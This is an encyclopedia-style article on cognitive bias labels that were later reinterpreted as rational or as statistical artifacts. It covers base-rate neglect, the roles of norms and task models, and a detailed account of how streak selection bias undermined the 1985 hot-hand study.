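# Cognitive bias labels later reinterpreted as rational or as statistical artifacts

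## What makes a choice count as a cognitive bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgment or choice. Unlike an ordinary slip, it recurs in the same direction. Psychologists and economists have described dozens of such errors since the 1970s, including overconfidence, neglect of background frequencies and excessive impatience. Later researchers traced some of these errors to the way their predecessors had measured behavior. In other cases, they concluded that people had been solving a different problem from the one the experimenter intended, or that the standard of correctness did not suit the situation. Defenders of the original findings have answered many of these criticisms, and several disputes are still open.

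A *bias label* is the claim that a pattern of judgment or choice is a systematic error. Such labels have consequences outside the laboratory. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024), a leading critic's own account of the debate over these labels, describes how the British government set up a Behavioural Insights Team when many officials had come to believe that people need protection from their own irrationality. Programmers who want a machine to infer people's wishes from their choices must similarly decide which choices to treat as mistakes.

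### The heuristics-and-biases program

Psychologists once took a more favorable view of human judgment. In experiments in the 1960s, they used two bags of colored chips, one 60% red and 40% blue and the other the reverse. Participants watched chips being drawn from one bag and stated how sure they were which bag it was. The experimenters compared the answers with Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) recounts that people adjusted their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, and that a 1967 review concluded that probability theory was "a good first approximation" to the psychology of inference.

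In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) argued that people judge probabilities with a few heuristics, simple rules that ignore part of the available information. People judge how likely a man is to be a librarian by how much he resembles one (representativeness), and how common an event is by how easily examples come to mind (availability). They also estimate numbers by starting from some value and adjusting it too little (anchoring). Tversky and Kahneman thought these rules were "usually effective" but also produced predictable errors. They compared the rules to judging distance by sharpness, which works well until hazy air makes objects seem farther away than they are.

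To show this, they looked for problems in which probability theory gives a definite answer. In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches and judged how likely it was that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group learned that the sketches came at random from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the person is an engineer equal the odds in the pool multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the sketch. Since both groups had the same evidence, the first group's odds should have been higher than the second's by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4. The two groups gave nearly the same answers. Both answered 50% for a man named Dick, whose sketch was written to give no clue to his profession, although people who had no sketch correctly answered 70% and 30%.

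In another problem, 95 students judged which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Of these students, 53 answered that the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. Births are close to an *i.i.d. sequence*, a series of independent outcomes that all have the same probabilities, like tosses of one coin. If they are i.i.d. and boys and girls are equally likely, the small hospital should pass 60% on about 15% of days (about 55 a year) and the large one on about 7% (about 25), because the share of boys varies more in small samples.

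These problems are easy to grasp and require no model of how people think, which helps explain why they spread so widely. Gigerenzer reports that by 2020 the 1974 article had over 15,000 citations, while the favorable 1967 review had only 479. But as Hahn and Harris point out, showing that people break a rule of probability does not establish how much breaking it harms them in ordinary life.

### Norm, task model and statistic

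Calling the answers to the engineer problem an error depends on a norm, a task model and a statistic. The *norm* is the standard of correct judgment, for which Tversky and Kahneman used Bayes' rule. The *task model* is a researcher's assumption about what problem people face and what they know and want. Tversky and Kahneman assumed that participants believed in the random draw and were trying to report a probability. The *statistic* measures the gap between behavior and the norm, in this case by the difference between the two groups' answers. Other bias labels depend on the same three elements, though these are not always stated.

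The usual norm for choices, as opposed to beliefs, is expected utility. An option's *expected value* is the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes, so a 30% chance of $10 has an expected value of $3. Expected utility replaces the dollar amount with u(x), which is how much the person values outcome x. An option's score is then the sum of p × u(x) over its outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions chooses as if maximizing this sum. One condition is that the person can rank any two options and that the rankings never run in a circle. Another is that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. The conditions don't restrict what a person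 may value.

Tversky and Kahneman held that rational probability judgments must be consistent with one another and with everything else the person believes. For example, a gambler may think tails becomes more likely after each successive head. His probabilities may fit together perfectly, but they contradict his own belief that earlier tosses don't affect later ones. Tversky and Kahneman conceded that no simple formal procedure can check whether judgments fit a person's other beliefs.

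Task models tend to go unnoticed because most of them are obviously right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a psychologist who studies how people add two numbers and presumes that they are trying to add them. Someone who sees a 2 and a 2 and answers "22" has made a mistake if they were trying to add the numbers, but not if they were trying to put the digits side by side.

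### An umbrella on a day with a 30% chance of rain

A commuter reads that the chance of rain is 30% and takes an umbrella. The day stays dry. Did she make a mistake?

A woman who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30% makes a mistake if the norm is to prepare for the most likely weather, since a dry day is more than twice as likely as a wet one. Meteorologists have long used a different norm, which *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, 2021) applies to companies that receive tornado warnings. Protection costs C whatever the weather, while going without it has an expected cost of P × L, where P is the probability of bad weather and L is the loss it would cause an unprotected person or company. Protection is therefore cheaper on average whenever P is greater than C/L. If carrying the umbrella is a nuisance worth $2 and a soaking would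 do $10 of harm, the threshold is 20%, so she is right to take it at 30%.

Under the same norm, changing the task model can change whether her choice is an error. If she is wearing an old raincoat and a soaking would cost her only $5, the threshold rises to 40% and taking the umbrella becomes an error again. An onlooker cannot see what a soaking would cost her or be sure what she took the forecast to mean. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. New York was the only city where a majority gave the meteorologists' meaning, which is that it rains on three out of ten days with conditions like these. A commuter who thinks the figure means rain for 30% of the day assumes it will rain and packs accordingly.

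The choice of statistic can also change whether her behavior looks biased. If an observer follows her for 100 such days, and she carries the umbrella on all of them, the expected number of days it stays shut is 70. That count makes her look as if she overestimates rain. Yet at the original costs of $2 and $10, she spends $200 on carrying the umbrella, against an expected $300 for soakings without it, and someone who followed the cost rule perfectly would have the same expected count. A short record can also mislead. If the days are independent and each has a 30% chance of rain, the chance of five dry days in a row is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17%, so after a working week about one in six sensible commuters will seem never to have needed an umbrella.

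### How a bias label fails

A choice can be wrongly labeled a cognitive bias because the statistic used to judge it is biased. An *estimator* is a rule for calculating an unknown quantity from data, and its *bias* is the difference between its average result over many samples and the true value. Averaging data from more people reduces the estimator's *variance*, which measures how widely its results scatter around their own average, but doesn't reduce its bias. If an estimator falls below the true value on average and the researcher doesn't know it, people who correctly believe in an effect can seem to believe in something that doesn't exist. Their apparent error is then a *statistical artifact*, produced by the way someone selected, scored or analyzed the data. The best-known example concerns the hot hand, a rise in a player's chance of success during or after a run of successes.

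Calling an estimator statistically biased in this sense is not a criticism, and Hahn and Harris warn against confusing such bias with irrationality. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and someone estimates that figure from five days of records. The share of rainy days in the record is an unbiased estimator. Another estimator adds one imaginary rainy day and one imaginary dry day before taking the share, which is what Bayes' rule gives for a person who starts out thinking all rates equally likely. Its average result is about 36%, so it is biased. But its variance is about half as large, and its average squared error, which equals the squared bias plus the variance, is 0.025, compared with 0.042 for the unbiased estimator. The advantage disappears when the true rate is close to zero or one, but the biased estimator is still more accurate on average over the whole range of possible rates.

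A bias label can also be wrong because the person was solving a different problem from the one the experimenters intended. Participants in the engineer study had only the experimenters' word that the sketches were drawn at random, but the experimenters had made them up. If a sketch might have been picked because it sounds like an engineer, the proportions in the pool matter less. Gigerenzer reports that when he and two colleagues let participants draw the descriptions from a real urn, the neglect of the proportions largely disappeared. This is good evidence that the original assumption about which problem participants were solving was unreliable. It is less clear why the urn helped. Drawing from it may have made the sampling believable, or it may have reminded participants of the pool.

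The remaining possibility is that the norm does not fit the environment. A doctor who reads a scan and always chooses the diagnosis under which that scan would be more likely is using what signal detection theory calls the "unbiased" criterion. If 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and the criterion flags 90% of them along with 10% of the healthy, the doctor flags 9 people who have cancer and 99 who do not. Hahn and Harris conclude that a rational person should favor one answer when one condition is much rarer than the other or one kind of mistake is much more harmful, and that experimenters seldom establish what their participants believe about the rarity of the conditions or the harm of the mistakes. A more radical doubt concerns expected utility theory itself. Leonard Savage, the statistician who gave the theory its modern foundation, thought it ridiculous, according to Gigerenzer, to apply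 it outside "small worlds" in which a person knows every possible future state and every consequence of every action.

It is not always clear whether a mistaken bias label comes from a wrong model of the task or a wrong norm. An animal that prefers food A to B, B to C and C to A breaks the rule against circular rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work showing that such choices can maximize an animal's intake when the options on offer carry information about what will be available next. One biologist may withdraw the label because the rule does not apply here, and another because the rule is sound but the experimenter left that information out of the description of the options.

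### Missing effects and harmless ones

Researchers may withdraw a bias label because they can't find the effect, or because they accept the effect but doubt that it is an error. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1973 that people misjudge how often letters appear in different positions in words because some words come to mind more easily than others. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues repeated the study in 1998, they found no such systematic pattern. By contrast, studies have repeatedly found that people respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts, such as a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate. Hardly anyone disputes this framing effect, but researchers disagree about whether it is an error. Several psychologists have argued that speakers choose their wording to convey something, so a surgeon who mentions survival may be hinting at a recommendation, and a good listener picks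 up the hint. The framing effect can be used to predict behavior under either interpretation, but anyone who wants to correct that behavior needs to know which interpretation is right.

People can also depart from a suitable norm but lose almost nothing by it. Hahn and Harris therefore call a way of judging harmfully biased only if it is wrong on average, across a broad range of situations, and leads to losses. The range must be broad because the same habit can look like opposite faults. People who give too little weight to background frequencies will be too quick to diagnose a rare disease and too hesitant to diagnose a common one, so an experimenter who tests only one kind of disease will see only one of these faults. In many laboratory choices, the options are so close in expected value that picking the worse one hardly matters. Gigerenzer adds that he and two colleagues searched more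 than 100 studies of circular preferences for evidence that people who held them lost money through repeated trades, and found none. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the original experimenters had looked for such losses.

### Three views of the right standard

Disputes over particular labels reflect three views of what a norm should be. Supporters of *logical norms* judge people's judgments and choices by the rules of logic, probability theory and expected utility, which Kahneman and Tversky used to score their participants. Supporters of *optimization under limits* ask for the best use of limited time, memory and information. Savage worried about a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π, because strict expected utility theory requires the person to know the digit even if calculating it would cost more than the prize. Supporters of *ecological rationality* judge a decision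 rule by how well it works in a given kind of environment.

Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who introduced the phrase "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, wanted a standard that real organisms could meet with the information and computing power they have. Both the ecological group and the optimizers say they follow him, and Gigerenzer, who belongs to the ecological group, complains that the optimizers have appropriated the phrase. He also rejects a suggestion by three philosophers that the two sides in the debate over human rationality differ only in emphasis, like people who call the same glass half empty or half full. He thinks they disagree about what rationality is. Someone whose rough rule violates a law of probability but predicts well is mistaken by logical norms and successful by ecological ones, while an optimizer would first ask how much more information and computing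 power a better method would have needed.

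## Why the original hot-hand test was biased against finding streaks

Nearly every basketball player, coach and fan believes in the hot hand, and for about thirty years most researchers who study judgment thought they were wrong. Both sides accept that a player has no hot hand if he makes every shot with the same probability, whatever happened on earlier shots, and that anyone who sees one in his record is mistaken. They disagree mainly about what the records contain, and much of that disagreement comes from a single estimator.

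### The Cornell experiment

The label goes back to *The Hot Hand in Basketball*, in which the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky (1985) compared shooting records with coin tosses. If a player who makes half his shots has no hot hand, his hits and misses should look like a sequence of heads and tails. They examined shots from 48 home games of the Philadelphia 76ers and free throws by the Boston Celtics, but neither source allows a reliable test. Opponents have reason to guard a player more closely after he has made a few shots, which can hide a hot hand, and a pair of free throws is too short for a streak.

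They therefore also ran a controlled experiment, which Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, regard as central to the 1985 paper's conclusion. Fourteen men and twelve women from Cornell University's basketball teams took undefended shots with money at stake. Each player shot from a distance at which the experimenters expected him or her to make about half the shots, and moved to a new spot after every attempt. Of the 26 players, 23 took 100 shots, and the others took 90, 75 and 50.

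The psychologists calculated each player's shooting percentage right after three or more hits in a row and right after three or more misses in a row. The players averaged 49% after hits and 45% after misses. A paired t-test on the players' individual differences gave a p-value of .49, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about half the time if the true average difference were zero. Streaks of one and two shots gave no better evidence of a hot hand. The psychologists concluded that shooting was "analogous to coin tossing" and that belief in the hot hand was "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".

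Basketball professionals were unimpressed. Red Auerbach, who had coached the Celtics to many championships, responded, "So he makes a study. I couldn't care less." Academics found the result more striking because of such reactions, since experts with a great deal at stake seemed unable to give up a mistake. In 2011, Kahneman called the hot hand a "massive and widespread cognitive illusion". Miller and Sanjurjo list 23 works that use the hot hand fallacy to help explain how investors, sports bettors, casino gamblers or lottery players behave. The NCAA, which runs American college sports, also told readers on its website that the hot hand does not exist, according to *Momentum Isn’t Magic*, an essay by the same two economists in Scientific American. The word "fallacy" seems to have come from later writers. Miller, quoted in *the original hot hand preprint* (2015), a post on the statistician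 Andrew Gelman's blog, notes that the psychologists wrote of a "cognitive illusion" in 1985 and again in two articles in 1989.

### Three tosses of a coin

The 1985 test wrongly assumed that, with a fair coin, heads make up on average half of the tosses that follow heads. The assumption was so natural that nobody in the debate had checked it until Miller and Sanjurjo showed that it is false for any sequence of fixed length.

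They imagine a researcher, Jack, who tosses a fair coin three times. Whenever a toss lands heads, he writes down the result of the next one. At the end, he works out the share of heads among the results on his paper. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Results Jack writes down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
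| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

In two of the sequences Jack has nothing to write down, so there is no share to calculate. The other six shares add up to 2½, so their average is 5/12, or about 42%. Jack will see only one sequence, but this is the average share he should expect before he starts.

The coin is fair, and four of the eight results Jack writes down across the whole table are heads. The shortfall comes from giving every sequence the same weight. HHH contributes two heads and THT contributes one tail, yet each counts as a single sequence, so a head in HHH has half the influence of the tail in THT. An earlier version of the paper, Miller and Sanjurjo's *Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies* (2016), explains why this always works against heads. Jack writes down more results only when more of the early tosses are heads, and heads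 packed into a few tosses tend to follow one another. The sequences with the most results therefore tend to have the highest shares of heads, and a simple average gives them too little weight.

Someone could make money from this bias by selling a $5 lottery ticket on four tosses of a fair coin. The ticket pays $10 if heads make up more than half of the tosses that follow heads, and nothing if they make up less than half. If they make up exactly half, or if no toss follows a head, the seller starts again with four new tosses. Of the 16 possible sequences, four win, six lose and six lead to another round. The buyer therefore wins 40% of the time, so the ticket is worth only $4, even though the game looks fair.

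### The theorem and its proof

Miller and Sanjurjo call the effect *streak selection bias* and prove that it occurs in every i.i.d. sequence of at least three trials. Let n be the number of trials, p the probability of success on each and k the length of the streak, where p lies strictly between 0 and 1 and k is no larger than n − 2. Take all the trials that come right after k successes in a row, and calculate the share of them that are successes. Provided that there is at least one such trial, the theorem states:

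expected share of successes after k successes < p

The proof turns the expected share into the probability of a single event. Suppose Jack puts all the results he has written down into a bucket and draws one at random. Before he tosses the coin, the chance that he will draw a success equals the expected share of successes. The remaining step is to show that this chance is below p.

In their essay, Miller and Sanjurjo explain this with 100 tosses and streaks of three. Suppose Jack draws the result of toss 42, so tosses 39, 40 and 41 were all heads. If toss 42 was also heads, toss 43 follows three heads as well, so its result is in the bucket too. If toss 42 was tails, the streak is over, so the results of tosses 43, 44 and 45 can't be in the bucket. Tails on toss 42 therefore leaves fewer results, on average, for Jack to draw from, which makes him more likely to draw toss 42. By Bayes' rule,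 his drawing toss 42 is evidence that it was tails. The same argument applies to every toss except the last, which has no later tosses to affect, so the overall chance of drawing heads is below one half.

The same reasoning gives the exact answer for three tosses. If Jack draws the result of toss 2, toss 1 must have been heads. If toss 2 was heads, the result of toss 3 was also in the bucket, and he had a 1/2 chance of drawing toss 2. If toss 2 was tails, it was the only result in the bucket, and he was certain to draw it. The odds of heads against tails are therefore 1/2 to 1, so the probability of heads is 1/3. If he draws toss 3, the probability of heads is 1/2, because toss 3 is the last and its result can't add another to the bucket. He is equally likely to draw either toss, so the overall probability of heads is the average of 1/3 and 1/2, which is 5/12.

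This version of the problem is nearly equivalent to the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that has no prize behind it. The contestant should then switch to the remaining door, since the host may have left it shut because the prize is there. Many able mathematicians refused to believe this at first. Miller and Sanjurjo report a similar reaction to their own result, with nearly all the researchers and students they asked convinced that the share of heads must average one half. Gelman accepted their argument in a July 2015 blog post, *hey guess what there really is a hot hand*.

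### How large the bias is

The size of the bias depends mainly on how few trials qualify. In a sequence of n trials, the expected number that come right after k successes is (n − k) × p^k. Longer streaks are rarer, so they leave fewer qualifying trials and produce a larger bias, while longer sequences usually reduce it. For a fair coin:

| Tosses (n) | Heads in a row before the toss (k) | Expected number of qualifying tosses | Expected share of heads |
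|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 42% |
| 10 | 1 | 4.5 | 45% |
| 100 | 1 | 49.5 | 49.5% |
| 100 | 3 | 12 | about 46% |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 35% |

For streaks of one, the expected share has an exact formula. If q = 1 − p, it is:

[p − (1 − qⁿ)/n] × n/(n − 1) ÷ (1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

There seems to be no simple formula for the expected share of successes after longer streaks, so Miller and Sanjurjo calculate it by computer. The bias also affects events less likely than heads. If each trial has a 25% chance of success, then in 100 trials the expected share of successes after three in a row is only 16%.

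Part of the bias resembles drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. If a player makes 50 of 100 shots and one of those hits comes right before the shot in question, 49 hits remain for the other 99 places. The expected hit rate is therefore 49/99, or 49.5%, which accounts for all of the bias when a streak is a single hit. For streaks of three, the same reasoning gives 47 hits in 97 places, or 48.5%, but the true figure is about 46%. The rest of the bias arises because streaks overlap. Four hits in a row contain two streaks of three, so the shots that follow streaks come in clumps, and a sequence with a long clump of hits counts no more in the average than a sequence where only one shot follows a streak and it misses.

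Adding up the tosses from many sequences before calculating a share removes most of the bias. In the three-toss table, this gives 4 heads out of 8, or one half. As Jack pools more repetitions of his experiment with the same coin, the share approaches the true probability. He could also avoid the bias by tossing the coin until he has written down a fixed number of results, instead of stopping after a fixed number of tosses.

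Pooling causes a different problem when the players differ in ability. Suppose one player always makes 60% of her shots and another always makes 40%, and neither ever has a hot hand. The better player has many more streaks of three hits, so she takes most of the shots that follow such streaks, while the weaker player takes most of the shots that follow three misses. The pooled hit rates are about 55% after three hits and 45% after three misses, which looks like a hot hand of nearly 11 points even though neither player has one. Researchers therefore can't simply combine all the shots from the Cornell experiment.

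### Correcting the Cornell results

The Cornell test compared two biased shooting percentages. In 100 shots, a consistent 50% shooter should make about 46% of the shots that follow three hits and, by symmetry, about 54% of those that follow three misses, an expected difference of −8 percentage points. The psychologists used zero as the benchmark, so the observed difference of +4 points seemed negligible, but it is 12 points higher than expected from a consistent shooter.

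Not every player made half of their shots, so Miller and Sanjurjo also corrected the results one player at a time. They calculated the difference expected from a consistent shooter with the same number of shots and the same overall success rate, then subtracted it from the player's observed difference. For one man who made 54 of his 100 shots, the difference rose from +6 to +14 percentage points. For another, who took only 50 shots, it rose from +7 to +24, because the bias is larger in a shorter record. This method covers 25 players. It leaves out one woman, who made a quarter of her shots and never took one right after three hits.

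After the correction, the average difference across these players rises from +3 to +13 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.7. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 4 to 22 points, which excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. For comparison, the gap in accuracy between the median and the best three-point shooter in the National Basketball Association (NBA) in the 2015–16 season was 12 points. The number of players who lean toward streakiness rises from 15 to 19 of the 25. Five players individually show a statistically significant hot hand, when about one would be expected by chance.

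The 13-point figure warrants some caution because only 313 of the experiment's 2,515 shots came right after three or more hits, and three of the players took just three such shots each. Individual results also vary widely. One man made 83% of his shots after three hits and 35% after three misses, while two others have differences of −33 points even after correction. The estimate also changes with the definition of a streak, to 10 points (standard error 6.9) for streaks of four and 5.4 points (standard error 3) for streaks of two.

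If players do have hot spells, shorter streaks should give a smaller estimate, because a couple of hits is weak evidence that a spell has begun. Miller and Sanjurjo give the example of a player who normally makes 40% of his shots, makes 60% when he is hot, and is hot for a fifth of his shots. Three hits in a row are (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4, times as likely when he is hot, so they raise the odds that he is hot from 1:4 to 3.4:4, a probability of 46%. If his state lasts through the next shot, he will make about 49% of his shots after three hits and 41% after three misses, so a true rise of 20 points looks like a rise of 8. In a record of 100 shots, streak selection bias would hide roughly all of that 8-point rise.

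This dilution also explains why other tests in the 1985 paper found nothing. Some of them effectively compared shots taken after one hit with shots taken after one miss. For a consistent shooter taking n shots, the expected difference is exactly −1/(n − 1), or about −1 percentage point over 100 shots. Streak selection bias is therefore too small to have affected those results much. Miller and Sanjurjo argue that a single hit is too weak a sign of a player's state for such tests to detect a hot hand. This claim about statistical power is part of a wider dispute.

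Miller and Sanjurjo also pooled the Cornell shots. The simple pooled estimate is +17 points, which is too high for the reason shown in the example of the 60% and 40% shooters. Allowing each player a separate success rate removes that error but brings back streak selection bias. Correcting for this bias as well gives an estimate of +13.9 points, with a standard error of 5.8. Players with more shots after streaks have more influence on this estimate, so it describes the average shot rather than the average player.

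### The permutation test

Subtracting the expected difference from each player's result corrects the average but not the shape of the distribution. For a player who has made 50 of 100 shots, 63% of the possible orders of hits and misses give a difference below zero, and the median is −6 points. Since the average is lower, at about −8, slightly more than half of consistent shooters would appear streaky after the correction. The count of 19 out of 25 is therefore a little weaker as evidence of streaks than it would be if consistent shooters had an even chance of appearing streaky.

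A permutation test avoids both problems. It starts from the fact that if a player has the same chance of success on every shot, and the shots are independent, then every order of his hits and misses is equally likely. The researcher doesn't need to know what that chance is. Take a player who makes his first two shots and misses the next two, and use streaks of one to keep the numbers small:

1. Calculate the difference for the actual record, HHMM. The player made one of two shots after a hit and none of one after a miss, so the difference is +50 points.
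2. Rearrange the two hits and two misses in every possible way, and calculate the difference for each order. HHMM and MMHH give +50 points, HMMH and MHHM give −50, and HMHM and MHMH give −100.
3. Count how many orders give a difference at least as large as the actual one. Two of the six do, so the p-value is 1/3, and this record is no evidence of a hot hand.

The six differences average −33 points, although every order has the same hits and misses, so zero is the wrong benchmark for a result of +50. The permutation test avoids the bias because it applies the same calculation to the actual record and to every rearrangement, so the bias lowers the estimate and the benchmark equally. It also allows for the lopsided distribution, since the researcher counts the orders directly instead of assuming a bell curve.

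A player who makes 50 of 100 shots could have made them in more than 10²⁹ possible orders. Miller and Sanjurjo found a way of grouping these orders that gives the exact distribution, though many random shuffles would give nearly the same answer. To test all the Cornell players together, they shuffled each player's shots separately, so that variation in ability between players would not be mistaken for streaks. They then put each player's difference on a common scale and averaged the results. The average was significant at the 1% level, in line with the corrected t-tests, and five players again showed a significant hot hand individually.

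The test can reject the idea that a player's shots are like coin flips, but it can't identify why they aren't. A player who warmed up over the session would have his misses clustered at the start and his hits at the end, which looks much like a hot hand. The 1985 paper counted such shifts in ability as part of what people mean by a hot hand, so explaining streaks this way doesn't support its conclusion that there was no hot hand. The cause still matters to a coach deciding whether three straight hits are a reason to pass to that player again.

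### Other shooting studies

Later studies that seemed to confirm the 1985 result used the same kind of comparison. Avugos and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013 with Olympic players, who took only 40 shots each. The players made about 52% of their shots after three hits and 54% after three misses, which looks like a slight tendency for streaks to end. But for a 50% shooter taking 40 shots, the difference expected by chance is −20 points, so the corrected difference is +18. In another part of the study, players rated how sure they were of each shot before taking it, and the correction changes the difference there from −9 to +11. These corrections are rougher than those for Cornell because Avugos and colleagues did not share their raw data. Miller and Sanjurjo had to use published averages and assume that the players made half of their shots, as the design intended.

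Koehler and Conley found no hot hand in four years of the NBA's annual three-point contest, but half of the players in their 2003 study had taken 49 shots or fewer. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, the economist and the legal scholar who wrote *Nudge*, described the contest as an ideal place to look for a hot hand because it features elite shooters and no defenders. The economists Miller and Sanjurjo collected television broadcasts of the contest from 1986 to 2015 for *Is it a fallacy to believe in the hot hand* (2021). A round is 25 shots, as Significance's *has the hot hand effect finally been proven* explains, so the 33 players who met the study's 100-shot minimum had each shot at least four rounds. After correction, their shooting percentage was 8 points higher on average following three hits than following three misses. Eight of them individually showed a significant hot hand, compared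 with the one or two expected by chance.

Two other experiments had fewer players but far more shots per player. Jagacinski, Newell and Isaac published one in 1979, six years before the Cornell paper, but hot-hand researchers overlooked it until Gilovich pointed it out to Miller and Sanjurjo. Its six players took 540 shots each over nine sessions, and their corrected average difference is +7 points. In Miller and Sanjurjo's own experiment, eight players took at least 900 shots each, and the average was +4 points. One player was consistently streaky in sessions spread over six months, with a difference of 11 points.

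All of these corrected averages are positive, which would be unlikely if the hot hand did not exist. They shrink as the number of shots per player grows, from 18 points with 40 shots to 4 points with 900 or more, though this pattern may be accidental because the players and settings differ. The largest estimates come from the shortest records, where they depend most on the correction, so the smaller figures are probably a better guide to an average shooter. Miller and Sanjurjo consider even the smaller figures conservative, because three hits in a row are an imperfect sign of a hot spell and an average can hide a few very streaky players among many steady ones.

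This evidence overturns the claim that the hot hand does not exist. The 1985 paper also claimed that people overestimate the hot hand, and Data Colada, a blog on research methods, points out that a real hot hand and an exaggerated belief in it can coexist.

### A possible source of the gambler's fallacy

The bias in the original hot-hand test could also explain why experience does not cure the opposite mistake, the gambler's fallacy, in which a person expects a streak in a random sequence to end. Miller and Sanjurjo's 2016 paper describes someone who watches many short sequences, notes the share of successes after a streak in each, and gradually revises a belief about the chance of success. The person gives a share based on M outcomes a weight of M^α, where α measures how much attention they pay to sample size. If α is 1, a share based on ten outcomes counts ten times as much as a share based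 on one, which is equivalent to pooling the outcomes, and the person eventually learns the true probability. If α is 0, all sequences count equally, and someone who watches enough sets of three coin tosses will become convinced that heads follows heads only 5/12 of the time. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *How Experience Confirms the Gambler's Fallacy when Sample Size is Neglected*, find that even partial neglect of sample size keeps the belief below the true probability. People do neglect sample size in other tasks, including the problem of the two hospitals. Experiments could test the model's predictions that the fallacy is stronger in people who have seen shorter sequences or who pay attention only to longer streaks. Farmer, Warren and Hahn, in *Who “Believes” in the Gambler’s Fallacy and Why*, tested a related account, in which limits on attention and short-term memory restrict people's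 experience of random sequences. On either account, the gambler may remember his experience fairly accurately, but he will still lose money if he raises his bet because he thinks tails is due.

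## Whether people still overestimate the hot hand

Basketball fans can be right that a player gets hot and still exaggerate the effect. *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists* (Simonsohn, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which Stephen Curry makes 45% of his three-point shots in general and 50% after two hits in a row, but fans expect him to make 60% after two hits. They expect a rise of 15 percentage points when the real rise is 5.

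Ritzwoller and Romano (2021), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, distinguish three questions that researchers often conflate: whether shooting is streaky, how large and how common the streakiness is, and whether people overestimate it. As long as psychologists thought that shooting was not streaky, they could call any belief in the hot hand a mistake without measuring how strong the belief was. If shooting is streaky, showing that people are biased requires measuring the real effect and the believed effect in the same units. Correcting for streak selection bias changes only the estimate of the real effect. Ritzwoller and Romano quote the economist Daniel Benjamin, who concluded in 2019 that the correction "re-opens–but does not answer–the key question" of whether people believe in a stronger hot hand than really exists.

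Simonsohn thinks the 1985 paper claimed both that the hot hand is roughly zero and that people perceive too much of it. In his view, only the first claim has been refuted. Miller and Sanjurjo told him that this is technically correct but understates the old position. They said that for decades, researchers who wrote that people "overperceive" the hot hand meant that people see something that does not exist.

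### One streaky player out of 26

Ritzwoller and Romano reanalyzed the Cornell data with permutation tests, which compare a player's record with random shuffles of the same shots. They tested each of the 26 players separately. At the usual 5% level, 26 tests have a 74% chance of producing at least one false positive if nobody is streaky, so they used a stricter threshold that holds this overall chance to 5%. Only one man, "Shooter 109", passed it consistently. He missed his first nine shots, soon afterwards made 16 of 17, then missed 15 of 18, and then made 16 in a row. About one in 10,000 shuffles of his shots looks as streaky. The 1985 paper mentioned his result but added that "we might expect one significant result out of 26 by chance". Chance could easily produce one barely significant result in 26 tests, but it would produce one as extreme as his in only about 1 in 400 experiments of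 this size.

They also tested the whole group in eight ways, using two measures for streaks of one, two, three and four shots. Four of the eight tests were significant at the 5% level. Without Shooter 109, only one was, and Ritzwoller and Romano conclude that the evidence against random shooting in this experiment is limited to him. This slightly overstates the case, because the test that is still significant compares shots after three hits with shots after three misses, which is the comparison behind the corrected difference of 13 points, and the other 24 players still average about 11 points. But a result that is significant only for streaks of three is weak evidence about the typical player.

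### How many shots a test needs

Such fragile results are common in small experiments. Ritzwoller and Romano show that, for a steady 50% shooter who takes n shots, the difference between the hit rate after k hits and the hit rate after k misses has a variance of about 2^(k−1)/n. For streaks of three, the standard error is therefore about 2/√n, which is 20 percentage points for one player with 100 shots and 4 points for the whole Cornell experiment.

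How large an effect should an experiment be able to detect? Ritzwoller and Romano suppose that half of all players are steady, while the others shoot 3.8 points better than usual after three hits and 3.8 points worse after three misses. They took this figure from the 2018–19 NBA season, where it is half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of players' shooting percentages. A streaky player would thus swing between the level of a fairly poor professional shooter and that of a fairly good one within a single session, which they consider generous. The difference across all players, steady ones included, would then average 3.8 points. Their formula gives each experiment's *power*, the chance that it detects an effect of this size:

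| Experiment | Total shots | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell, 1985 | 2,515 | 4.0 points | 24% |
| Jagacinski and colleagues, 1979 | 3,240 | 3.5 points | 29% |
| NBA three-point contest | about 5,600 | 2.7 points | 41% |
| Miller and Sanjurjo's own | 8,400 | 2.2 points | 54% |

A test with 80% power would need about 17,000 shots, twice as many as the largest of these experiments included. Ritzwoller and Romano say the data therefore can't show whether the hot hand is small or large.

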